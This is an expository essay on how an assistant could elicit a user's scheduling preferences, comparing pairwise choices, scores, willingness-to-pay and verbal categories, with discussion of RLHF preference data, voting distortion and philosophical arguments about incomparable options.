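A comparison has only two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and can carry more. Comparisons can therefore be less error-prone per answer and still produce worse estimates overall. Shah and colleagues worked out that comparisons produce better estimates when their noise is low enough, relative to the noise in scores, to make up for carrying less information.

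Suppose that people give *n* answers about *d* items. If they score, each item receives *n*/*d* scores, and averaging them leaves a mean squared error per item of

*d* × *σ*<sub>c</sub>² / *n*

where *σ*<sub>c</sub> is the noise in one score. Fifty scores for five days, with noise of 20 points, leave 5 × 400 / 50 = 40, which is a typical error of about 6 points. If they compare instead, spreading the *n* answers evenly over all pairs, then for large *n* the worst-case error of the best possible method lies between

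0.0008*κ* × *d* × *σ*<sub>o</sub>² / *n* and (5/*κ*²) × *d* × *σ*<sub>o</sub>² / *n*

Here *σ*<sub>o</sub> is the noise in one comparison, and *κ* is Φ(2*B*/*σ*<sub>o</sub>) × (1 − Φ(2*B*/*σ*<sub>o</sub>)), where *B* is the farthest any item may lie from the average. As the noise gets smaller relative to *B*, *κ* gets smaller and the two bounds get farther apart.

The factor *d*/*n* is the same for scoring and comparing, so it cancels. The better method therefore depends on the two noise levels and *B*, not on the number of answers or items. But the theorem gives almost no help in finding the threshold. If *B* equals *σ*<sub>o</sub>, *κ* is about 0.022, and comparing is certain to be better only if a score is about 100 times as noisy as a comparison. Scoring is certain to be better only if a comparison is more than 200 times as noisy as a score. Any realistic case falls between these two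 limits. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose when the noise is low, and leave the exact boundary to later work. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower bound in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

Shah and colleagues advise trying both comparisons and scores on a few items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise in each. An assistant has no true values to check its user's preferences against, but it could ask the same questions again a week later and count the changed answers. A user may still give the same wrong answer both times.

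The researchers also tested the rule on three of their tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and a matching model to the scores, and checked the estimates against the true values. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330). For misspelled words, where the two forms were about equally noisy, scores gave a slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order better on all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

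The result for distances is doubtful here too. The scorers' tau was 0.085, so about 46 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. That fits the original error table but is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent in the revised one, and the journal version prints both. The piano notes are better evidence, with a tau of 0.513 for comparing and 0.304 for scoring.

### Judging gestures and translations

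*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons on a judgement that has no right answer: how human-like computer-generated gestures looked. People agreed with each other more when comparing pairs (0.77, against 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they finished each page about 6 seconds faster.

A study of translations had a less favourable result. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 16 students to rate 800 English translations of German sentences from 1 to 5, and 14 others to choose between the same translations in 400 pairs. They repeated some items so that they could measure how consistent each person was, as well as how much people agreed with each other. They measured both with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement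 and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | no equivalent |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between people, keeping only the most self-consistent | 0.51 | 0.39 |

For an assistant with one user, the most relevant row is agreement with oneself. Participants agreed with themselves more when comparing pairs, but there were too few participants for the difference to be statistically significant. They found pairs only slightly easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 for single translations on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). They had trouble with pairs when the two translations were similar or similarly bad. When rating a single translation, they found it hard to weigh different kinds of mistake against each other.

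The fairest reading of these results is that ratings and pairwise comparisons are about equally reliable. The bottom row seems to favour ratings, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) presents those figures as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But the figures come from only eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 people who judged pairs, selected with different cut-offs. When Kreutzer and colleagues instead dropped the most contested translations, pairs scored higher, at 0.35 against 0.32 for ratings.

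Kreutzer and colleagues collected these judgements to train a translation system, and found that a model learned more from the ratings than from the pairwise comparisons. That result comes from 2018 systems and a very small dataset, so it is more dated than the agreement figures, which describe people.

Ratings and comparisons can also give different answers about which item is better. In the gesture experiment, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.45. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover found that when people judged answers written by language models, the preferences implied by ratings conflicted with direct comparisons about 60 percent of the time. People tended to rate denser answers higher but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers side by side. This looks like the pattern with bets, in which the form of the question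 changes what people pay attention to. If so, switching from scores to comparisons changes which preference the agent learns, as well as how noisy it is.

### What badly scaled scores still tell

Many researchers who distrust scores keep the order and throw the numbers away. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this can waste information even when nobody knows how people use the scale. (Nihar Shah is also the lead researcher of the experiments on Mechanical Turk.)

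Suppose a user wants the better of two meeting rooms, and two colleagues have each tried one, assigned at random. Anna is lenient and would give the better room 0.9 and the worse one 0.7. Ben is strict and would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The user doesn't know how either colleague scores and sees only one score from each. Neither colleague can rank the rooms, having tried only one, so with rankings alone the user could only toss a coin.

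Always picking the room with the higher score is no better in this example. If Anna tried the better room, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the higher one is right. If Ben tried it, they are 0.3 and 0.7, and the higher one is wrong. But the gap is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and a rule can exploit that. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring room with probability

(1 + *g*/(1 + *g*)) / 2

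where *g* is the gap. It is right 72 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second, or 54 percent overall. However strangely the two colleagues use the scale, this rule always beats a coin toss, provided that each would give the better room the higher score. The randomness is essential, because Wang and Shah also prove that no fixed rule can guarantee an improvement.

The guaranteed gain can be tiny, and Wang and Shah's proof assumes that each person's scores agree with her own ranking. They exclude quick online tasks, where people often spend little time on each answer, because the scores there may not agree with the ranking. The Mechanical Turk experiments were tasks of this kind. So if a user scores her days with some care, the assistant shouldn't discard the numbers merely because it doesn't know how she uses the scale. If she scores in a hurry, her scores may not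 match her real ranking, and the theorem no longer applies.

### How many questions a ranking takes

With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five weekdays make 10 pairs, ten options make 45, and the 120 possible combinations of day, hour and place make 7,140. The *Car Preference Dataset*, which records people's choices between cars, covered all 45 pairs for ten cars. For twenty cars, it used random subsets of 38 of the 190 pairs.

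An agent doesn't need every pair if the answers are transitive, because it can infer some of them from the others. A good sorting method needs at most 7 questions for five days and 22 for ten options. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, found that even with randomly chosen pairs, the number needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. (They compared this approach with majority votes on labels, not with scores, and it did better under most conditions when the task was subjective.)

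Asking directly about strength of preference takes far more questions than asking about order. The user would have to compare differences, for example by saying whether moving from Thursday to Wednesday is a bigger improvement than moving from Friday to Monday. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, calculate that ten options require 45 questions for the order and 4,950 for the strengths. The number of questions about strength grows with the fourth power of the number of options.

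People also make more mistakes as they tire, so a long session may lose some of the accuracy gained by comparing. Ranking several options at once is quicker but takes more memory. Shah and colleagues cite advice to ask about no more than seven options at a time. Five weekdays are within that limit, and most users could rank them in a single sentence.

### Cycles and menus

Unlike scores, comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. A user might prefer Wednesday to Thursday, Thursday to Tuesday, and Tuesday to Wednesday. Such a cycle violates transitivity, so no utility function fits it.

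Cycles can arise from noise alone. If she is nearly indifferent between three days and answers each question more or less at random, her answers will form a cycle about a quarter of the time. When the days are further apart, with Wednesday at 100, Thursday at 90 and Tuesday at 50, Thurstone's model with *σ* at 20 produces a cycle only about 1 percent of the time. An assistant that finds a cycle should therefore first suspect that she values the days about equally, and ask again.

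Other cycles come from the way a person compares options. Suppose the user compares days on travel, office noise and how late she can sleep, and prefers whichever day is better on more of these.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Wednesday | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Noise | Thursday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Sleep | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |

She prefers Wednesday to Thursday for travel and sleep, Thursday to Tuesday for travel and noise, and Tuesday to Wednesday for noise and sleep. She will give these answers every time, so repeating the questions won't remove the cycle. Amos Tversky demonstrated repeatable cycles in choices between gambles in 1969, although he had selected participants who seemed prone to them. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a stable cycle. If she picks Wednesday over Thursday and Thursday over Tuesday 60 percent of the time each, the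 model implies that she picks Wednesday over Tuesday 69 percent of the time.

Asking for scores would hide a cycle like this without resolving it, since any three numbers can be put in order. An efficient sorting method can also hide it, by inferring the third comparison from the first two instead of checking it. A few redundant questions are therefore worth asking.

A user's choice between two options may also depend on what else is on offer. Suppose she is torn between Wednesday at eight in a nearby office and Thursday at eleven across town. If the assistant adds Thursday at eleven in an even more distant office, the original Thursday meeting may look more attractive because it is clearly better than the new one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect for consumer choices in 1982. The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists, cannot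 represent this effect because it assumes that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. With the earlier utilities for Wednesday and Thursday, the odds are about 1.65 to 1 whether or not Tuesday is also on the list.

A ranking the assistant builds from pairwise comparisons may not predict what the user would choose from the full list. If there are only a few days to choose from, the assistant can show her all the free ones at once and ask again if the list changes.

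## What a ranking leaves out

Suppose the user needs to schedule a client call and a staff meeting. She prefers Monday to Tuesday for both, but she has only one free hour on Monday, so one of them has to be on Tuesday. Even if both rankings are accurate, the assistant can't tell from them which meeting to put on Monday.

If moving the client call off Monday would lower her utility by 50 points and moving the staff meeting would lower it by 10, the call should get Monday. If the losses were reversed, the staff meeting should get it, but her rankings would be the same.

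Scoring each meeting separately doesn't solve this, because the two sets of scores need a common unit. If the assistant sets Monday at 100 and Tuesday at 0 for both meetings, both losses come out at 100 because of how it built the scales.

### Comparing answers one prompt at a time

Language model training has the same gap, according to Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). Developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. In both methods, the choices show which response is better but not how much the difference matters.

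Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, Model A is better by 99.6 overall.

They prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always pick the best available model, however many comparisons it has. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model gives the better response to one of them. Two people agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because both people answer every comparison identically, the training method must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.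 In the scheduling case, the meetings correspond to prompts, the days to responses and the two possible schedules to models.

In practice, training trades prompts off against each other. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27 percent got worse on the measure that training is meant to improve, even though the average improved.

Someone could reply that the Bradley-Terry formula already infers strength from how often people choose each option. But nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which leaves no frequency to measure. (A reward model can make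 up for this to some extent by pooling similar pairs, but pooling doesn't help with the spelling example.)

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking for willingness to pay. They hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, a labeller chose the better response and stated the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some pairs, labellers measured value against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale.

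In one pair with a high value (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other contained only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. The labellers had the impression that stating a payment made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer, but this was not timed.

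Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the choices with DPO and another on the payments with a variant they call cardinal DPO. On pairs that neither model had seen, the payment-trained model predicted the stated payments with 55.92 percent less squared error. They take this as evidence that the payments contain information about how strong the preferences are, because they would expect similar errors if the payments only added noise.

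That inference is doubtful, because cardinal DPO trains a model to minimise this error and ordinary DPO does not. Suppose the payments were pure noise with mean zero and variance *V*. A model trained to match them would learn to predict roughly zero, and its mean squared error would be about *V*. A model whose predictions had the same mean and variance as the payments but were unrelated to them would have an error of 2*V*. The payment-trained model would have about half the error without having learned anything about how strong the preferences were.

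Their best evidence comes from a smaller experiment that closely resembles the two-meeting problem. Labellers compared responses to three prompts and stated payments for them. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those three prompts. The payments correctly predicted the labeller's preference in 90 percent of 401 cases, and the choices alone did so in 83 percent. The two methods gave different predictions in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the payments were right in 32 of these, the choices were right in 4, and the labeller liked both models equally in 12.

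The result doesn't depend on treating the payments as the truth, but it has weaknesses. The same people stated the payments and then judged the models, so some may have added up their own numbers. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results. The choices alone gave the right answer five times out of six, so strength of preference changed the decision in only a minority of cases.

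In an ordinary training run with the labellers' judgements, the benefits were less clear.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
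| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This is roughly the pattern the theory predicts. Overall, the payment-trained model was correct about as often as the other model, but it did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as almost 55 percent more wins. That is accurate, but the difference is only about two wins in 100, and they give no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on a training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. A higher value brought both models down to 34 percent on the first measure, and a lower value put them at 50 and 65 percent.

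In a further test, a reward model replaced the labellers and reported the exact difference between each pair of responses. Training on those differences produced an average reward 50 percent higher than training on choices. This suggests that perfect reports of preference strength are valuable, but it doesn't show how well people can report that strength.

The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum point to earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. Labellers would distort the comparisons if they overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for example because paying for safety sounds responsible. Overstating every payment by the same proportion would only change the unit. The labellers also didn't agree closely. Agreement on a small shared set was about 67 percent, and if that figure means agreement on which response is better, guessing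 would give 50 percent.

### One question about both meetings

Whitfill and Slocum's subtitle is *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*, but their theorem covers only comparisons of responses to the same prompt. It doesn't cover comparisons of whole models, and those don't require anyone to state a number. The same is true of schedules. The assistant can ask:

"Would you rather have the client call on Monday and the staff meeting on Tuesday, or the reverse?"

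If she chooses the call on Monday, she would lose more by moving the call than by moving the staff meeting, which is all the assistant needs to know. She is still ranking two options, but each option now includes both meetings. Whitfill and Slocum used the same kind of question when they asked labellers which of two models they preferred overall.

The question also covers effects that separate losses miss. If the user needs figures from the staff meeting for the client call, moving the call to Tuesday might matter little to her, as long as the staff meeting comes first. Someone comparing two whole schedules can take this into account, but an assistant that adds up a separate loss for each meeting cannot. Whitfill and Slocum's theory treats a model's value as a sum over prompts, which is more reasonable for unrelated requests to a language model than for meetings in one person's week.

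The drawback is that the number of bundles grows quickly. Two meetings can fill two slots in only two ways, but five meetings can fill five slots in 120 ways, and ten can fill ten slots in 3,628,800. Even finding only the best of 120 schedules, by dropping the loser after each comparison, takes 119 questions. The comparisons also get harder as the bundles grow. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two real language models, so they ask about single responses instead.

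Many scheduling conflicts are much smaller than this. If five meetings compete for one hour on Monday, and the four that don't get it move to Tuesday, there are only five possible schedules, and an agent can find the best one by asking four questions.

Knowing which meeting matters most is sometimes not enough to choose a schedule. Suppose the client call takes two hours, and the staff meeting and a job interview take one hour each. The user has two free hours on Monday, so she can keep either the call or both of the other meetings on that day. If moving the call means a loss of 50 and moving each of the others means a loss of 30, the assistant should move the call, even though it matters most, because 50 is less than the combined loss of 60. To work this out, the assistant needs to either ask her to compare whole schedules or know roughly how large the losses are.

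### When several people vote

The same problem arises when the preferences belong to different people. Suppose four colleagues are choosing between Monday and Tuesday for a meeting, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two colleagues who slightly prefer Monday | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Each of two colleagues who strongly prefer Tuesday | 0 | 1 |
| Total for the group | 1.02 | 2.98 |

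The rankings are tied two against two, so a voting rule that uses only rankings has no basis for choosing. If it picks Monday, the group gets about a third of the utility it would have got from Tuesday. A rule that breaks ties in favour of Tuesday is no safer, because the people who prefer Monday could just as easily be the ones with strong feelings.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, named this loss *distortion*. They were writing about software agents, which, unlike humans, usually do have an exact utility for each candidate. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value, over all utilities that people might have, of

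(total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the option the rule picks)

A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. In the example, the ratio is 2.92, and it approaches 3 as the slight preference for Monday shrinks. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues) gives an almost identical example and mentions choosing a meeting time as one use of the theory.

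Anshelevich and colleagues report that if each person's utilities add up to 1, the worst-case distortion from picking the option with the most first places grows with the square of the number of options. No rule can do better unless it makes some choices at random. The distortion of the Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, has no upper limit.

Rules that use only rankings can do much better if each person's dislike of an option is assumed to be a distance, as when everyone minds only how many hours a meeting is from her ideal time. Some rules then always choose an option whose total distance is at most three times the lowest possible. The exact strength of preferences is usually impossible to learn, but *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves* (2019) argues that some information about strength is often available and leads to better group decisions.

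All these figures depend on adding one person's utility to another's, although each person's unit is arbitrary. Suppose the two colleagues who prefer Monday feel everything 100 times as strongly, so that each has a utility of 51 for Monday and 49 for Tuesday. Monday then becomes the better choice, with a total of 102 against 100 for Tuesday. The ratio also depends on the zero point. If we add 1 to every number in the table, the ratio falls from 2.92 to 1.39, although the group still loses the same 1.96 by meeting on Monday.

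An assistant that weighs one user's meetings against each other avoids this difficulty, because she can compare the losses herself.

### Distortion in training language models

Language models learn from the choices of many people who want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, which again makes utilities comparable between people, and that each person's choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter *β* sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. At *β* = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

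If each person answers only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*β*</sup>)

At *β* = 5, this is about 2.5. More participants don't help, even if there are infinitely many of them.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. Suppose 20 percent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 80 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At *β* = 5, the minority picks A over another response 99 percent of the time, and the majority does so 38 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

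How much a training method loses beyond this minimum depends on how it combines the choices. RLHF fits one set of rewards to everybody, as though the choices came from a single person. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about *β* when *β* is large. Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. DPO has the same problem. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mix. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. The researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't show how much utility people lose with the models they use.

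The limit also depends on having many people who each provide very little information. If one person compared the same options many times, and her mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model, how often she chose each option over another would reveal her utilities, and the distortion would disappear. An assistant with a single user is closer to that situation, but it would have to ask the same questions repeatedly, and large differences in utility would still be hard to measure.

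### Asking how much without asking for a score

An assistant can learn how strong a preference is in several ways that don't require a score out of 100.

| Method | A question about the client call | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Would you take the call on Monday and the staff meeting on Tuesday for certain, or an 80 percent chance of both on Monday and otherwise both on Tuesday? | Her attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer |
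| Trade-off | How much earlier would you start work to keep the call on Monday? | An early start is equally unpleasant whichever meeting it is for |
| Verbal category | Would moving the call to Tuesday be a weak, moderate or strong loss? | "Strong" means the same for every meeting |
| Money | What is the most you would pay to keep the call on Monday? | Each extra dollar is worth the same to her |

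Gambles over whole schedules put both meetings on one scale, where having both on Monday is 100 percent and having both on Tuesday is 0. Suppose moving the call to Tuesday is a loss of 50 and moving the staff meeting is a loss of 10. Then having only the call on Monday is as good as an 83 percent chance (50/60) of having both on Monday, with both on Tuesday otherwise. Having only the staff meeting on Monday is as good as a 17 percent chance. If the losses add up, the user's two answers must sum to 100 percent, so the assistant can check them. A sum well above 100 could mean that the user dislikes risk or treats the certain schedule as already hers, which are familiar problems with standard gambles. It could also mean that the loss from moving one meeting depends on when the other is held.

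Trade-off questions avoid probabilities. If the user would start 60 minutes early to keep the call on Monday but only 15 minutes early for the staff meeting, the call should get Monday. This assumes only that earlier is worse. When the call competes with two other meetings, the assistant has to add minutes together, which works only if each extra minute is equally unpleasant. That is rarely true of early mornings, because starting an hour early is often more than twice as bad as starting half an hour early.

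Health care researchers often infer trade-offs from choices instead. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another. *Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* used this method to estimate how long patients would wait for benefits such as an extra year of graft survival. Patients who were better with numbers chose more consistently, and the same pattern appeared in experiments on COVID-19 vaccination and rheumatoid arthritis. The estimated waiting times for two of the features did not differ significantly between more and less numerate patients, but the researchers warn that mixing the groups could bias the results. People who struggle with numbers can therefore find a question difficult even when they don't have to give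 a score.

The best-developed method that uses only words is MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), which Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick (2004) describe in *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH*. The user compares two options at a time and rates the difference in value between them as none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for numerical values for the options that make every difference in a stronger category larger than every difference in a weaker one.

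Suppose she calls the difference between Wednesday and Thursday weak and the difference between Thursday and Tuesday strong. The numbers must then satisfy

*v*(Thursday) − *v*(Tuesday) > *v*(Wednesday) − *v*(Thursday) > 0

Scores of 100, 90 and 50 for Wednesday, Thursday and Tuesday fit her description, but so do 100, 80 and 50. Since many scales fit, the assistant has to pick one or ask more questions. It can also use her words to catch mistakes. If she called the difference between Wednesday and Tuesday weak too, no numbers would fit, because that difference includes the strong one between Thursday and Tuesday.

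Categories need far fewer questions than direct comparisons of differences, because one word for each pair of options is enough, but they are less precise. If the user calls the loss strong for the client call and weak for the staff meeting, the assistant can give the call Monday. If she calls both losses moderate, the assistant can't tell whether to move the call or the meeting. It also can't tell whether one strong loss outweighs two moderate ones.

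In *Tailoring value elicitation to decision makers' numeracy and fluency*, Fasolo and Bana e Costa (2014) compared direct rating, which asks for numbers, with MACBETH, which asks for judgments in words. People who were good with numbers found it easier to express their values as numbers, and people who were good with words found MACBETH easier. The experiment measured how easy people found each method, not how accurate their answers were, but it still counts against building an assistant that accepts only words.

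Money is the most convenient unit for an assistant, because it can add and compare amounts across any number of meetings. Money is also the closest unit to a bare score, and most of the problems with prices apply to it, including the effect of arbitrary starting points. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a person's utility rises in proportion to her money, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. This is plausible for small sums and one person, but not between people who differ in wealth. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which removes differences in wealth. But it also removes real differences in how much people care, so someone with only trivial meetings would end up with the same spread of values as someone with urgent ones.

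With a single user, an agent can sensibly ask for verbal categories first, then ask her to compare whole schedules when the categories don't resolve a conflict. If she rates both the client call and the staff meeting "moderate", asking which of two schedules she prefers settles the conflict without requiring her to assign a numerical value to a Monday.

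## What "Wednesday or Thursday" says about a preference

When an assistant asks which day to book, the user may answer "Wednesday or Thursday" without ranking or rating the days. This answer is a day set, a list of days joined by "or", and it can mean at least four things. She may like the two days equally, find both good enough, be unable to compare them, or be busy on the other three days.

Each meaning has a formal counterpart. W ≽ T means "she likes Wednesday at least as much as Thursday". *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) uses this relation to define indifference and incomparability as in the table, where *m* stands for a day she would only just accept.

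| Reading | Formal statement | Follow-up question | Answer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | W ≽ T and T ≽ W | "What if Wednesday came with a slightly nicer room?" | "Then Wednesday." |
| Both good enough | W ≽ *m* and T ≽ *m*, and *m* is better than every other day | "Both days are open. Which would you rather have?" | Any answer, including the name of one day |
| Not comparable | Neither W ≽ T nor T ≽ W | "What if Wednesday came with a slightly nicer room?" | "I still can't say." |
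| Only free | W and T are possible and the other days are not | "If you could move your other appointments, would you pick a different day?" | "Yes, Monday." |

The readings overlap, because two days can be both good enough and equally good. It therefore helps to ask about the three days she left out before asking about the two she named.

In *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning*, Jérôme Lang sorts outcomes into impossible, bad and good. In his hiring example, an employer with two vacancies can't hire three people and would rather not hire candidate D. Similarly, if Friday is impossible for the user, the assistant should never offer it, but if Friday is only unwelcome, the assistant can still offer it when Wednesday and Thursday both fall through. Learning how people usually interpret "or" takes experiments, but an assistant can ask this user what she meant.

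### Telling a tie from a gap

A user who likes two days equally and a user who can't compare them may both decline to choose. According to *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014), Leonard Savage's decision theory treats the two cases as one. If a user prefers neither day, the theory counts the days as equivalent, so she shouldn't mind letting a coin decide.

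Bonatti and his colleagues give a counterexample. Bob wants piano lessons and is considering Mary's three-person class at $20 and Carl's one-to-one class at $35. If someone asks which he prefers, he will probably say he doesn't know and has to attend the trial lessons first. He wouldn't flip a coin, so the two classes aren't equivalent for him.

Offering to flip a coin is a quick test, but a busy user may accept the coin just to end the conversation. A more demanding test comes from philosophy. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. With W⁺ for the same Wednesday in a nicer room, it runs as follows:

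1. Wednesday is neither better nor worse than Thursday.
2. W⁺ is better than Wednesday.
3. W⁺ is not better than Thursday.
4. So Wednesday and Thursday are not equally good.

The last step relies on transitivity. If both days had a utility of 90 and the room added 1, W⁺ would have 91 and beat Thursday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), the same argument about preferences is older than Raz's version. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

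An assistant should run the test in both directions. If the user doesn't prefer W⁺ to Thursday, they may have preferred Thursday to Wednesday all along. In that case they would clearly choose a slightly improved Thursday over Wednesday, so asking about that pair would reveal the preference.

Random error is harder to exclude. Suppose that the two days are exactly equal, that the room is worth 5 points, and that her choices follow Thurstone's model with *σ* at 20. She will choose W⁺ over Thursday only 60 percent of the time. If the assistant took a single choice of Thursday as proof that the days weren't equal, it would be wrong about her 40 percent of the time. With an improvement worth 40 points, she would choose W⁺ 98 percent of the time. Although a big improvement can also decide between options that were never equal, noise is an unlikely explanation if she still can't choose after one.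 *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* calls versions of the argument that use big improvements "seemingly more promising".

### She may only be unsure

One objection is that the user does prefer one of the days, or likes them equally, and hasn't worked out which. Donald Regan argues that this is always so, because if we describe any two things fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Step 3 of the argument would then describe her ignorance rather than a fact about the days. Bob does seem not to know yet, since the trial lessons are supposed to settle the question.

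John Broome blames vagueness instead. Suppose we line up all possible Wednesday meetings, from dreadful to excellent, and compare each with the same Thursday meeting. The Thursday meeting is better than the worst of them and worse than the best, but there is a zone in the middle where neither day seems better. Broome thinks "Wednesday is better" is neither true nor false in this zone, much as "he is bald" may be neither true nor false of a man with thinning hair. His argument depends on a principle about comparatives, and other philosophers have found many counterexamples to it. Some of them still favour vagueness because it is the simpler explanation. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so we may not need incomparability as well.

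One reply to Regan is that the difficulty can remain even with full information. Suppose a Wednesday meeting means missing her daughter's recital and a Thursday meeting means missing her own choir's last rehearsal. She may know exactly what each day would be like and still find neither better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's preferences really are incomplete.

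Chang instead concludes from her own argument that such options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to have been equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and she argues that improving that sculptor in small steps until he matches Michelangelo can't make him incomparable with Mozart. Boot rejects this reasoning and thinks the small-improvement argument supports Raz's incomparability.

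The assistant doesn't have to decide between parity and incomparability, because neither shows which day to book. It does need to know whether more information would help, so it can ask, "Is there anything that would settle it for you?" If the user says it depends on whether Anna can come, the assistant should ask Anna. If nothing would settle it, the assistant has no reason to wait, but it shouldn't record the two days as tied.

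### Acceptable and unacceptable days

Economists call a person's preferences dichotomous if the person divides the options into good and bad and is indifferent within each group. A utility function for such preferences needs only two values, such as 1 and 0. Approval ballots, on which voters tick every candidate they would accept, collect preferences in this form.

Five days can be ranked in 120 ways without ties. If "Wednesday or Thursday" means that she prefers those two days to the other three, only 12 rankings remain, because the top two can be ordered in 2 ways and the other three in 6. She has settled 6 of the 10 pairs without comparing any pair directly. If she only meant that she is free on those days, all 120 rankings remain.

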